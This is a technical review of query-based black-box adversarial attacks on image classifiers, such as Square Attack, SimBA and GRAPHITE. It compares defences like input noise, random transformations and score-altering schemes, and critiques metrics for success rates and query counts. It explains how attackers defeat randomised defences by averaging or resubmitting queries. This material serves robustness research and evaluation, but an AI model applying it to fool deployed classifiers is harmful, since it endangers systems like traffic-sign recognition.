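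Noise also protects less against an attacker with another source of information. The Subspace attack takes its search directions from surrogate networks and uses queries to choose among them. It still succeeded on 61.2% of ImageNet images with noise of 0.01, compared with nearly 100% without a defence.

### Random crops and rotations

The defender can change the geometry of each query instead of adding noise. Ali, Azad and colleagues (2025), in *Random transformations to improve mitigation of query-based black-box attacks*, tested two such changes on networks trained on adversarial images. One crops the picture at random, with a limit of 80%, and enlarges the result to full size. The other rotates the picture by up to 10° either way.

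The attacker ran Square Attack for 10,000 iterations and averaged over 10 random versions of each candidate, for a total of 100,000 queries. A stronger attacker averaged over 50 versions and had 500,000 queries. The defender also combined random versions to reach a final label, using 10 against the first attacker and 50 against the second. The last column of the table gives the results when the defender used only one version. All figures are robust accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.05.

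| Change to each query | ImageNet, attacker averages 10 | CIFAR-10, attacker averages 50 | CIFAR-10, attacker averages 50, defender uses one version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8% | 36.1% | 36.1% |
| Random noise | 18.1% | 46.1% | 37.4% |
| Random crop | 27.5% | 48.4% | 26.4% |
| Random rotation | 25.6% | 49.8% | 39.0% |

Most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 disappears when the defender uses a single randomly altered version of each query, and random cropping then does worse than leaving the query unchanged. One reason is probably that the attacker gets 10,000 tries, and a misclassification that happens by chance on any of them counts as a success. Combining 50 versions prevents most of these chance successes but takes 50 times as much computation.

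The test also gave the attacker scores from individual random versions, whereas a deployed system would more naturally return its combined answer. Qin and colleagues point out that combining predictions helps the attacker by removing some of the noise. The figures with voting may therefore overstate the protection.

Ali and colleagues say that random noise is vulnerable to averaging over 50 versions but random transformations are not. Their experiments can't establish this, because they used different networks for the two attackers. On CIFAR-10, noise and both transformations all had a smaller advantage over no randomisation against the stronger attacker. They note that an attacker who averages over more than 500 versions might do even better.

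The randomness itself matters. Rotating every image by exactly 10° lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 36.1% to 26.6%. The attacker could adapt to a fixed rotation, as with any fixed preprocessor.

The evidence is mixed on whether geometric changes defend better than noise. In Qin and colleagues' comparison on an ordinary Inception v3 network, noise of 0.02 defended better than random resizing and padding. Square Attack, averaging over five repeats, failed on 12.1% of images with noise and 6.9% with resizing and padding. Ali and colleagues found that random cropping and padding defended better than noise, but they tested an adversarially trained network and a defender who combined several versions.

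### Defences that alter the scores

By 2026, input noise had become a standard baseline for newer defences. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (October 2026) compares it with a defence that leaves the image unchanged and alters the returned scores. The table gives attack success rates for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with at most 1,000 queries per image and input noise of 0.01.

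| Attack | No defence | Input noise | Gradient confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, L-infinity | 99.4% | 80.5% | 30.7% |
| SignHunter, L-infinity | 99.0% | 66.5% | 14.5% |
| Square Attack, L2 | 87.8% | 24.9% | 4.2% |
| Bandit, L2 | 82.7% | 11.6% | 0.9% |
| BruSLeAttack, L0 | 79.8% | 82.9% | 38.6% |

The noise nearly stopped Bandit but had little effect on the L-infinity version of Square Attack, probably in large part because of step size. Square Attack changes whole patches by the full budget of 0.05, five times the strength of the noise, while Bandit's L2 version relies on much smaller differences. BruSLeAttack replaces entire pixels, and noise didn't reduce its success at all.

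The gradient confusion defence keeps the predicted class but changes the probabilities so that the slope an attacker would infer from them points away from the true one. It calculates the new probabilities from the network's derivatives, which adds about 15% to the running time. The total change across all classes is limited to 0.5. The defence uses no randomness, so repeating a query returns the same answer and averaging repeated answers does not help the attacker.

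The paper proves a lower bound on how often random search gets the sign wrong, a kind of bound that Qin and colleagues lacked. If the true and apparent gradients are 50° apart, the attacker gets the sign wrong on at least 28% of very small steps. For larger steps, the bound is reduced by a correction that grows with the number of pixel values, so it may fall to zero for a full-size image.

An attack can still succeed when 28% of the answers it receives are wrong. On ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle from the best direction during an attack was only 25° to 28°. A small step 27° off still makes 89% of the progress of a step in the best direction, so the angle alone seems unlikely to explain such a large drop in success.

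The adaptive tests were weak because neither adapted attack did better than the ordinary Square Attack it was meant to strengthen. On ViT-B/16, an ImageNet network, the ordinary attack succeeded on 33.8% of images, compared with 24.0% for Square Attack with averaging and 30.1% for Pendulum, a variant that reverses direction when progress stalls. The paper still treats 30.1% as the worst case.

In February 2026, Fu and colleagues proposed another score-altering defence, Dashed Line Defense, which needs no access to the network's derivatives. The defender divides the range of possible losses into wide bands and each band into narrow strips. In half of the strips, the reported loss falls as the true loss falls. In the other half, it rises as the true loss falls but never exceeds the values reported for the first half. Once an attacker accepts a candidate from the second kind of strip, every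 better candidate in that band looks worse. To escape, the attacker has to jump to the next band or accept steps that look harmful.

The defence could instead choose between the two rules at random for each query. Fu and colleagues reject this version because the attacker could repeat a query until both possible answers appeared, then use the higher one, which always falls when the true loss falls. They say this takes five queries on average when both answers are equally likely. The correct figure is three, the average number of coin tosses needed to see both sides, so the random version is easier to defeat than they suggest.

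They attacked 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs using Square Attack with 2,500 queries and an L-infinity budget of 0.05. They also tried three adaptations of the attack. The most effective against their defence was simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate, but less often as the search goes on. The table gives the accuracy under attack.

| Network | No defence, ordinary attack | No defence, annealing | Dashed Line, ordinary attack | Dashed Line, annealing | Input noise of 0.02, worst of four attacks |
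|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 1.6% | 58.1% | 72.3% | 60.9% | 53.1% |
| RegNet-Y | 3.1% | 61.5% | 76.4% | 66.3% | 53.8% |
| MaxViT-T | 15.1% | 78.0% | 91.0% | 81.4% | 73.0% |

Dashed Line Defense had the best worst-case accuracy on all three networks. But annealing did almost as badly against networks with no defence, so the 60.9% mainly reflects how inefficient annealing is. A more efficient attack that tolerates misleading scores could do much better. The comparison with input noise is also incomplete, because none of the four attacks averaged repeated queries.

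Gradient confusion and Dashed Line Defense both leave the predicted label unchanged, so a hard-label attacker can ignore the altered scores and attack as if there were no defence. Input noise disturbs the labels too, so it can also hinder hard-label attacks.

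## What counts as a successful attack?

Ali and colleagues evaluate their random crops and rotations by robust accuracy, while *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* reports attack success rates. The two measures divide by different numbers of images, so a defence can look better on one but not the other.

### Counting over all images or only the correct ones

Suppose an evaluator has N test images. The model classifies C of them correctly before the attack, and the attacker then makes it misclassify K of those C. This gives four figures:

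- Clean accuracy is C/N.
- The attack success rate is K/C.
- The error under attack is (N − C + K)/N, which includes the images the model got wrong anyway.
- Robust accuracy is (C − K)/N, or one minus the error under attack.

Since (C − K)/N equals C/N multiplied by (1 − K/C),

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

The table applies this to two invented models.

| | Model A | Model B |
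|---|---|---|
| Test images | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct before the attack | 750 | 600 |
| Lost to the attack | 600 | 450 |
| Still correct | 150 | 150 |
| Attack success rate | 80% | 75% |
| Error under attack | 85% | 85% |
| Robust accuracy | 15% | 15% |

Models A and B both classify 150 images correctly under attack, and A classifies more correctly without an attack. The attack success rate is still lower for B, because B started with fewer correct answers. Dividing the attacker's successes by all 1,000 images gives 60% for A and 45% for B, which makes B look even better.

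Something similar happens in Ali and colleagues' results for 500 pictures from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Clean accuracy was 36.0% and robust accuracy 14.8% with random noise, compared with 40.0% and 16.4% with random crops. Ali and colleagues present the extra 1.6 points of robust accuracy as a better defence. But the attack's success rates work out at 58.9% and 59.0% of the pictures each system classified correctly, so the gain came from higher clean accuracy. On the full ImageNet, crops were the better defence, with a success rate of 54.1% against crops and 68.1% against noise.

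The identity is exact only when clean accuracy and the success rate are measured on the same images and the same version of the system, with any defence switched on. The attack must also be untargeted, with success judged against the true label. The identity assumes that images the model misclassified before the attack stay misclassified, which is reasonable because an attacker who wants errors can leave them alone. The success rates for Ali and colleagues' tests are slightly inexact because Ali and colleagues measured clean accuracy by a vote over 50 random versions of each image but checked these attacks against a vote over 10.

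Papers don't always state the denominator of a success rate, but readers can sometimes infer it from the percentages. *Random Logit Scaling* used 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images and reports a 99.48% success rate for NES on an undefended ResNet-18. The denominator can't be 1,000, because the rate would then be a multiple of 0.1%. The network's accuracy was 95.53%, so it should have classified about 955 of the images correctly, and 950 out of 955 is 99.48%. The evaluation therefore probably excluded misclassified images.

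The gradient confusion results have the same feature, with a 99.38% success rate for Square Attack on an undefended network and 1,000 test images. Robust accuracy can't be worked out from that paper's tables because they give only the drop in clean accuracy, not the accuracy itself. The defence cut Square Attack's success rate to 30.7%, which would mean a robust accuracy of 65.8% for a network with 95% clean accuracy, but 62.4% for one with 90%.

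"Accuracy under attack" can also be ambiguous, because it may be measured over all photographs or only those the network classified correctly before the attack. Fu and colleagues attacked only correctly classified photographs, so the 72.3% they report for Dashed Line Defense on WideResNet-50 is one minus the attack's success rate. If the network classified 80% of all photographs correctly, its accuracy under attack over all of them would be about 58%.

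### Which errors count

A targeted attack can miss its target label and still cause an error. The classifier gave the adversarial baseball made by Athalye and colleagues its target label in 59 of 100 photographs and some other wrong label in 31 more, so the targeted success rate is 59% and the untargeted rate is 90%. Treating 59% as the total error rate would suggest that 41 photographs were still classified correctly, when only 10 were.

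For untargeted attacks, the evaluator has to decide which class the model's answer must differ from. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) gives three common definitions, in which f is the model, c gives the true class, x is the original image and x′ is the altered image.

- **Prediction change:** f(x′) ≠ f(x). The model changes its answer.
- **Corrupted instance:** f(x′) ≠ c(x). The answer differs from the true class of the original.
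- **Error region:** f(x′) ≠ c(x′). The answer differs from the true class of the altered image, for which there is usually no label.

If the model classifies the original image correctly and the alteration doesn't change what the image shows, all three definitions agree. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) makes this point about the first and the third. The definitions disagree on images that the model misclassifies from the start. If the model labels a cat "dog", the unaltered image already counts as a success under the corrupted-instance definition, without any queries. Under the prediction-change definition, the attacker still has to change the label, but changing it to "cat" counts as a success even though the model is now right.

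Model B misclassifies 400 of its 1,000 images before any attack. Under the corrupted-instance definition, these all count as successes, so including them raises the attack's success rate from 75% to 85%. Under the prediction-change definition, the rate could be anywhere from 45% to 85%, depending on how many of the 400 wrong answers the attacker changes.

The black-box evaluations that Suya and colleagues surveyed attack only images the model already classifies correctly, so any change in its prediction is an error. *Random Logit Scaling* defines success as a change from the model's own prediction, but describes the new class as "different from the correct one". These descriptions match only if the evaluation leaves out misclassified images, which it seems to have done, judging by its percentages.

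### Averages and thresholds

With random transformations, the result for each adversarial image is the percentage of trials in which it succeeds, instead of a yes or no. An evaluator can average these percentages over all images, or set a threshold and count the images that reach it. The average is 50% if half of the images always succeed and the rest never do, or if every image succeeds in half of its trials. With a threshold of 80%, half of the images pass in the first case and none in the second.

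Feng and colleagues list the transform-robustness of 90 GRAPHITE attacks between ten kinds of traffic sign, each measured with 100 transformations. The average is 75.3%, but the success rate varies greatly with the transform-robustness an attack must reach to count as successful.

| Transform-robustness required | Attacks that pass | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0% | 87 | 97% |
| At least 50% | 84 | 93% |
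| At least 80% | 45 | 50% |
| At least 90% | 17 | 19% |

One of the paper's most prominent results uses the loosest of these thresholds. The abstract reports successful attacks on 92.2% of pairs of signs, with an average of 566 queries, for GRAPHITE's lowest-query setting, which uses one transformation per measurement. This means that 1,665 of the 1,806 pairs got the target label under at least one of 100 transformations. Average transform-robustness was 19.9% over all pairs and about 21.6% over the successful ones, so successful attacks failed under nearly four out of five transformations on average.

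Feng and colleagues present this setting as suitable for purely digital attacks, or when low robustness is enough, and they point out that a sticker could cause an accident in just the right conditions. That concern is reasonable, but "at least one" is a poor threshold because it gets easier to pass with more testing. An attack that works under 3% of transformations has a 95% chance of working at least once in 100 draws, and one that works under 0.3% has the same chance in 1,000 draws.

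If an untargeted attack counts as successful when the classifier makes at least one error among the rotations and shifts tried, many images would count as successes without any attack. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) searched for the rotation and shift that would make a classifier misread an otherwise unaltered image. Accuracy fell from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. By that definition, about 97% of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 images and 59% of those from ImageNet would be successes with no other change. GRAPHITE's goal is harder to reach by chance because the classifier has to mistake the image for the target sign.

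The success criterion also varies within GRAPHITE's comparison of three simpler attacks. The plain boundary search only had to get the target label on the untransformed image, while the version with EOT had to reach 80% transform-robustness. The paper doesn't state a threshold for direct optimisation.

Under the 80% standard, the plain search's successes would fall from 90 to zero. Its transform-robustness averaged 1.52%, with a standard deviation of 4.26 points, and a single pair at 80% would have pushed the standard deviation above 8. The boundary search with EOT meets that standard more often than the full GRAPHITE attack, which reached 80% on only 45 pairs. But GRAPHITE needs far fewer queries and covers much less of the sign, and a success rate doesn't measure either of these.

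An average over only successful attacks can be just as misleading. Feng and colleagues compared their white-box GRAPHITE attack with Patch-PGD, which optimises a square patch at a few fixed positions. Among attacks with transform-robustness above 80%, Patch-PGD had the higher average, 95.3% against 80.6%. But only 4 of its 90 attacks exceeded 80%, compared with 84 for GRAPHITE. Over all 90 attacks, the averages were 10.2% for Patch-PGD and 77.5% for GRAPHITE.

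### When the unattacked image fails too

A steep angle or poor light can cause an error without an attack, so an evaluator has to measure clean accuracy under the same transformations as the attack. The success rate over views of an image is then the fall in accuracy divided by the clean accuracy, just as it is over a set of images. GRAPHITE's sticker, for example, cut OpenALPR's accuracy on one licence plate from 82.5% to 32.5%, so it caused errors in about 61% of the views that the program would otherwise have read correctly.

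Feng and colleagues tested their ten kinds of traffic sign without any attack, using the same range of random transformations. The classifier recognised nine of them under 88% to 100% of the transformations, but recognised the "end of overtaking limit" sign under only 73%. An untargeted attack on that sign would therefore have a 27% success rate even if the attacker changed nothing.

The baseline also helps interpret targeted results. The nine attacks that aimed to imitate the "end of overtaking limit" sign had an average transform-robustness of 73%, as high as the real sign's. Attacks imitating "do not enter" averaged 74%, but the classifier recognised the real "do not enter" sign 99% of the time, so these attacks still had much room for improvement.

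In the field tests, Feng and colleagues photographed a clean stop sign from the same 14 positions as the sign with stickers. The classifier recognised the clean sign in at least 67 of the 70 photographs (95.7%) taken in each lighting condition. The two attacks in the paper's main text got the target label in 86% to 100% of photographs, so ordinary errors explain very little of their success.

The baseline was much weaker on CIFAR-10. Feng and colleagues reduced the range of viewing angles from ±50° to ±10° and removed the lighting changes so that unattacked images would pass more than half of the transformations on average. They then attacked PatchGuard, a defence against adversarial patches, and reached an average transform-robustness of 72.5% over 50 pairs of images.

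An untargeted success rate would have meant little here, because the model might misclassify an unattacked picture almost half the time. The targeted success rate of 72.5% is more informative, because if those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each class would get only about 5% of the answers without an attack. But the 72.5% isn't comparable with the 77.8% for traffic signs, where the attacks had to withstand much stronger transformations.

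Athalye and colleagues avoid this uncertainty by giving both shares for the original and the altered images, under the same distribution of transformations.

| | Correct class | Target class |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 70.0% | 0.01% |
| Adversarial images | 0.9% | 96.4% |

The first column shows that 30% of the transformed originals were misclassified even without the attack. The second shows that almost none of them got the target label, so the attack accounts for nearly all of the 96.4%.

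The 2017 preprint by Ilyas and colleagues lists original accuracy next to attack success, but the two figures are not a before-and-after comparison. For the attacks without transformations, 77.2% is the share of original images classified correctly, and 99.2% is the share of adversarial images classified as a randomly chosen target class. A before-and-after comparison for the correct class would go from 77.2% to at most 0.8%, and one for the target class would start near zero.

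For the attacks with rotation, the figures are 80.0% and 95.7%. Eight correct answers on the ten images would give exactly 80.0%, so the first figure probably describes the upright images, not the random rotations behind the 95.7%. If so, the table doesn't show how often rotation alone caused an error, and the model had misclassified two of the ten images before the attack. Those two images could still be fair tests of a targeted attack, since the attacker had to make the model output one particular class.

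*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) reports a destruction rate, which is the share of adversarial images that the model classifies correctly again after a transformation. The denominator contains only images that the model classified correctly when clean and misclassified after the attack. If an attacker fools model A on 600 of the 750 images it classified correctly, and compression restores the right answer on 240 of those 600, the destruction rate is 240/600, or 40%. The attack success rate after compression is 360/750, or 48%.

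A low destruction rate doesn't necessarily mean a strong attack. If an attack fools the model on only 300 images and the transformation reverses 10% of those errors, the destruction rate is low but only 270 errors remain. The transformation may also cause errors itself. If it turns every picture black, the model recognises almost nothing, and the destruction rate is close to zero. Measuring the model's accuracy on transformed clean images would reveal this problem.

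### Sampling error and fresh transformations

A transform-robustness of 80% measured with 100 transformations is only an estimate. If the draws are independent, its standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04,

so the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way. With 1,000 transformations it falls to about 2.5 points.

This error has little effect on GRAPHITE's average over 1,806 pairs, because most of it cancels out. It has more effect on the scores of individual attacks and on whether they meet a threshold. In the list of 90 attacks, 47 have scores within 8 points of the 80% threshold, so testing with another set of 100 transformations could move many of them across it.

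The error becomes a bias when an attacker tests repeatedly and stops at the first score that meets the target. Suppose an image's true transform-robustness is 76% and the target is 80%. A test with 100 fresh transformations will reach 80% about one time in five. If the attacker repeats the test after each of 20 steps that don't improve the image's true robustness, the chance that at least one test reaches 80% is about 99%. Reporting the score from the test that ended the search would overstate the image's robustness.

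Reusing one set of transformations throughout doesn't solve this, because the search can adapt the image to that set. GRAPHITE's boundary search with EOT shows signs of the problem. Its 81 successful attacks have an average score of 80.01% and a standard deviation of 0.11 points, which is consistent with 80 attacks scoring exactly 80% and one scoring 81%. If each image had been tested on 100 new transformations, sampling error alone would have given a standard deviation of about 4 points. The published scores therefore almost certainly come from the tests that the search used to decide when to stop.

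The remedy is to draw new transformations after the image is finished and use them only for the final score. Athalye and colleagues did this for their simulated 3D objects. They optimised each surface pattern on one stream of random views, then chose among four settings partly by checking for about 90% success on 100 held-out views. For the final score, they sampled 100 views of each finished object. The average success rate was 83.4%, below the 90% or so they had aimed for. Some of the gap may come from settings that passed the held-out check by luck, but a group of objects with very low scores also pulled the average down.

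### When the same image can get different answers

Many attacks stop at the first misclassification to save queries. Ali and colleagues warn that on a randomised model this produces images that were "simply lucky" and fail when tested again.

Even a very small chance of error adds up over a long search. If each of 10,000 candidates had a 0.01% chance of being misclassified by luck, the attacker would have a 63% chance of at least one success, but the same image would almost certainly fail on a second try.

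Ali and colleagues therefore also ran a version of Square Attack that keeps lowering the loss until the budget runs out. They tested only the final image, using a vote over 100 random versions. The table gives robust accuracy for both methods when the attacker averages over 10 versions of each candidate.

| Images and defence | Stop at first misclassification | Test the finished image |
|---|---|---|
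| CIFAR-10, random noise | 53.5% | 54.3% |
| CIFAR-10, random crop | 53.5% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10, random rotation | 54.4% | 62.7% |
| ImageNet, random noise | 18.5% | 19.5% |
| ImageNet, random crop | 31.5% | 36.5% |
| ImageNet, random rotation | 29.0% | 35.5% |

On CIFAR-10, crops and noise tie when the attack stops at the first error, but crops lead by 8.5 points when only the finished image counts. The CIFAR-10 tests used 1,000 images and the ImageNet tests used 200.

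Lucky errors probably explain part of the difference, since crops and rotations can change a picture more than faint noise does. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of lucky errors, because the final vote covered 100 versions instead of 10 and the two attacks ran on different software. A cleaner test would resubmit the images at which the first attack stopped to the same system.

Defences that alter only the scores, such as gradient confusion and random logit scaling, don't have this problem, because they always give the same file the same label. A successful attack on them is permanent. If an evaluation stops at the first error for every defence, it also counts lucky errors under input noise that wouldn't recur, so it may make input noise look weaker than a test of the finished images would.

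Testing the finished image once can also understate the danger. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who submits the same file repeatedly and needs only one error. If the model is right with probability p on each independent try, the attacker's chance of succeeding within N tries is 1 − p^N. For an image that the model gets right 95% of the time, that chance is 5% with one try, 40% with ten and 99.4% with a hundred.

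To measure this effect, Lucas and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test picture and grouped the answers to simulate randomised smoothing, a defence that takes a majority vote over many noisy copies. They compared it with a version that reuses the same noise for every query, so that resubmitting a file always gives the same answer. The randomised version's accuracy fell as the number of tries increased, even with 100 copies in each vote, while the fixed version's accuracy stayed the same. The attacker could succeed by resubmitting unmodified pictures on which the vote sometimes went wrong. The experiment doesn't show that fixed noise is safer against an attacker who searches for a perturbation, since consistent answers make the search easier.

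Average accuracy on a single try isn't enough to predict the results of repeated tries. Suppose a model averages 50%. If it always gets the same half of the images right and the other half wrong, its accuracy stays at 50% however often the attacker tries. If it instead has a 50% chance of getting each image right on every try, it will get only 0.1% of the images right ten times in a row. An evaluator can cover both cases by submitting each finished image many times and reporting each image's error rate. The single-try rate suits an attacker with one chance, such as someone presenting one photograph at a checkpoint. The chance of at least one error is a better measure if the attacker can repeatedly upload the same file to a website.

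## How are queries counted, and when do averages mislead?

A success rate doesn't show how many queries the attacker needed, so most papers also report an average query count. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* lists both for the L2 version of Square Attack on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 1,000 queries per image. Against the undefended network, the attack succeeded on 87.76% of images and needed 466 queries on average. Against the gradient confusion defence, which alters the returned scores, it succeeded on 4.15% and needed an average of 21 queries.

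The second average is 22 times lower because it covers only successful attacks, and under the defence almost all of those are on images that fool the network within a few queries. The drop therefore doesn't show that the defence made attacks easier.

### Four ways to summarise the cost

Suppose an attacker tries five images with a budget of 1,000 queries each. Four attacks succeed, after 10, 20, 60 and 310 queries, and the fifth fails.

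| Summary | Value | What it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over successes | 100 | How many queries did a successful attack take on average? |
| Median over successes | 40 | How many queries did a typical successful attack take? |
| Mean with failures charged at the full budget | 280 | How many queries did the attacker spend per image tried? |
| Curve of success against queries | 20% by 10 queries, 60% by 60, 80% by 310 | What share of images can a given budget deal with? |

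Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, call the third summary the censored mean. In statistics, a censored value is one known only to lie above some limit. The fifth image might need 1,001 queries or a million, so the average number of queries needed to fool the network on all five is at least 280.

The curve contains the most information. If S(q) is the share of images on which the attack has succeeded within q queries, and B is the budget, then

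censored mean = Σ [1 − S(q)], summed over q from 0 to B − 1.

Each term is the share of images still unsolved after q queries, and the attacker makes one more query for each of those images. The curve also gives the median over all images, including failures. In the example, the median is 60, and it would remain 60 if the budget were 10,000 and the fifth attack still failed. This median can be computed only when more than half of the attacks succeed.

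Papers report different statistics as "average queries". The gradient confusion paper and *Square Attack* (2019) average over successful attacks only, while *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) includes failures, counting each as the full query budget.

### When hard images enter or leave the average

If a share s of attacks succeeds after m queries on average, the censored mean is s × m + (1 − s) × B. For the two gradient confusion results this gives

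- 0.8776 × 466 + 0.1224 × 1,000 ≈ 532 queries per image without the defence
- 0.0415 × 21 + 0.9585 × 1,000 ≈ 959 queries per image with it.

The calculation assumes that every failed attack used all 1,000 queries. An attack that stops early, for instance because it has no changes left to try, would use fewer.

Dividing the average number of queries per image by the success rate gives the number of queries per successful adversarial image, which is about 606 without the defence and 23,100 with it. An attacker who doesn't mind which images succeed could reduce the latter to below 2,000 by giving up on each image after 41 queries. This is because successful attacks on the defended network averaged 21 queries, so at least half of them must have taken fewer than 42. The defence still increases the number of queries needed, but the average of 959 mostly reflects the chosen query limit. With a limit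 of 10,000 and no further successes, it would be about 9,600.

A defence can also raise the mean query count over successful attacks. Random input noise cut the success rate of Square Attack's L-infinity version from 99.4% to 80.5%, and the mean rose from 112 to 179 queries. The noise removed some hard images from the average but also seems to have slowed the attacks that still worked.

The same problem arises when researchers compare attacks. *Square Attack* compares its L2 version with Bandit and SimBA-DCT, a form of SimBA that changes wave-like patterns instead of single pixels. The results below are for the Inception v3 network on ImageNet, with a budget of 10,000 queries. The censored means are calculated from the published rates.

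| | Square Attack | SimBA-DCT |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 7.1% | 35.5% |
| Mean over the attack's own successes | 1,100 | 651 |
| Median over the attack's own successes | 385 | 564 |
| Censored mean | 1,732 | 3,970 |
| Mean over images on which all three attacks succeeded | 352 | 647 |

SimBA-DCT looks faster by the first mean only because it failed on many of the images that took Square Attack the most queries. The paper points out that comparing the attacks only on images they all solved removes this bias. However, this comparison gives Square Attack no credit for solving images on which other attacks failed.

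Medians over successes can mislead in the same way. Tariolle and Yger modified untargeted attacks so that, after a short initial phase, the attacker aims for whichever wrong class has the highest score. They tested this change on ResNet-50, using a version of Square Attack that tracks only the true class's score. The success rate rose from 85% to 98%, but the median over successes also rose, from 335 steps to 756. The mean, which apparently counts each failure as the full 15,000 steps, fell from 2,601 to 1,791.

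The paper attributes the higher median to 13 hard images on which the attack had previously failed. Those images may not fully explain the increase, because with 100 images, 13 extra slow successes move the median only from the 43rd fastest success to about the 49th. The new method may also have slowed some attacks that already worked. Comparing query counts only on images where both methods succeeded would show whether it did.

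### What belongs in the count

*GRAPE* (2026), which introduces a score-based search method, counts one query each time the classifier returns scores for a candidate image. It includes the first successful query in the total and counts a failed attack as using the full query budget.

An attack's step count can differ from its query count because, as Fu and colleagues point out, producing one new candidate may take several queries. Tariolle and Yger set their budgets in steps, and SimBA averaged 1.4 to 1.5 queries per step because it may test a direction both forwards and backwards. At 10,000 steps, SimBA can therefore use 14,000 to 15,000 queries, while Square Attack uses 10,000.

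Repeated queries have a larger effect. An attacker who queries each candidate ten times to average out a defender's noise can test only 1,000 candidates with 10,000 queries. An attacker who measures each candidate on 100 transformed copies, as in GRAPHITE, can make only 100 such measurements. If an attack is instead allowed 10,000 steps and queries the model ten times per step, its real budget is 100,000 queries.

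The gradient confusion paper tests Square Attack with ten readings per candidate but doesn't say whether all ten count towards the 1,000-query budget. The results suggest they do. The defence always gives the same answer to the same image, so uncounted repeats should have left the success rate on ViT-B/16 near the ordinary attack's 33.8%. It fell to 24.0%, as one would expect if the attacker could test only 100 candidates.

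Finding the starting image for a hard-label attack also takes queries. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* describes the usual method as trying random noise or other pictures until one works. Each attempt is a query, though evaluators might treat the search as preparation and not count it. The paper's attack computes its starting direction from the original image without queries.

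Some attacks need preparatory queries only once per system. If preparation takes C queries and the attack takes q queries per image, the average for N images is q + C/N. Sitawarin and colleagues needed 632 queries on average to identify an arbitrary resizing step. Tuning can take far more. Trying ten settings on 50 images, with 1,000 queries per image for each setting, takes 500,000 queries. The table adds both counts to an attack that uses 1,000 queries per image.

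| Images attacked | Identification per image | Tuning per image | Total per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 632 | 500,000 | 501,632 |
| 100 | 6 | 5,000 | 6,006 |
| 10,000 | less than 1 | 50 | 1,050 |

Leaving preparation queries out of the count makes little difference for someone attacking a website with thousands of pictures, but they make up nearly all the queries for someone who needs a single picture to work. An attacker can avoid them by tuning on a local network, though the settings may then suit the target less well.

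Queries used in the final check count as part of the attack if the attacker needs the result. For example, an attacker may test the finished image on 100 new transformations to decide whether to keep searching, and those 100 queries count. They don't count if the attacker has already stopped and a researcher runs the same test to measure transform-robustness. A paper that reports the final check's queries separately from the rest lets readers use either definition.

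### How the ranking depends on the budget

The *Square Attack* paper calls 10,000 queries per image the standard budget. *STBA* (Liu, Lam and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual range as 10,000 to 100,000 and tests its own attack, which shifts pixels instead of adding noise, at 1,000 and 10,000. *GRAPE* uses 2,000 and 4,000. Among hard-label attacks, *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* uses budgets as low as 100.

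The attack with the highest success rate at one query budget may not have the highest at another. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), which introduced SimBA, SimBA-DCT's success rate rose faster at first, but ordinary SimBA's was higher in the end.

The small-query paper from 2024 gives exact figures for a wider comparison of hard-label attacks, tested on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that a ResNet-18 classified correctly. The L2 norm of the change to each image could be at most 10% of the image's own L2 norm. An attack that exceeded this limit or the query budget counted as a failure.

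| Query budget | SQBA | HopSkipJump | Sign-OPT | Biased Boundary Attack | Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38.4% | 1.2% | 8.5% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| 250 | 52.1% | 9.7% | 10.5% | 5.5% | 3.7% |
| 500 | 66.1% | 33.2% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 4.0% |
| 750 | 74.7% | 46.9% | 24.5% | 19.2% | 4.2% |
| 1,000 | 82.0% | 60.5% | 32.1% | 30.3% | 4.5% |

HopSkipJump came last at 100 queries but was the best of the four existing attacks from 500 onwards. Sign-OPT led those four at 100 queries, then barely improved until after 500. According to *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Sign-OPT typically samples 200 directions per step, so 100 queries don't cover even one step, and its early successes probably come from its starting points.

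SQBA, the paper's new attack, led at every query budget, but its advantage over HopSkipJump shrank from a factor of 32 to 1.4. SQBA takes search directions from a surrogate network, which helps most when the attacker has learned little from the target. On a version of ResNet-18 trained on adversarial images, the success rates at 1,000 queries were 22.5% for SQBA and 22.1% for HopSkipJump. The results don't show which attack would lead at 10,000 queries.

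A few success rates in the paper fall as the budget grows. Boundary Attack's rate on VGG-16, an ImageNet network, was 6.8% at 500 queries and 6.2% at 750. That can't happen within a single run, because the attacker keeps the best image found so far, so the results must come from separate runs. Differences of less than a percentage point may therefore be due to chance.

An attack that does well with few queries may also lose its lead at larger query budgets, because its rivals have more room to improve. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gave its own attack 1,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, Sign-OPT needed five times as many to reach the same success rate. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the rivals still had lower success rates with 50,000. The paper nevertheless concludes that existing attacks can come close to its own attack's success rate with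 50,000 to 100,000 queries or more.

A larger query budget can also reverse the ranking of two attacks by censored mean, because each failure adds more queries to the mean. Gupta and colleagues compare STROKE, which covers parts of an image with thin coloured rectangles, with IMPACT, which evolves irregularly shaped patches. The table gives their results for ResNet-50 with about 2% of the image covered.

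| | Success, 5,000 queries | Censored mean | Success, 10,000 queries | Censored mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STROKE | 96.8% | 700 | 98.4% | 796 |
| IMPACT | 94.2% | 676 | 96.4% | 1,044 |

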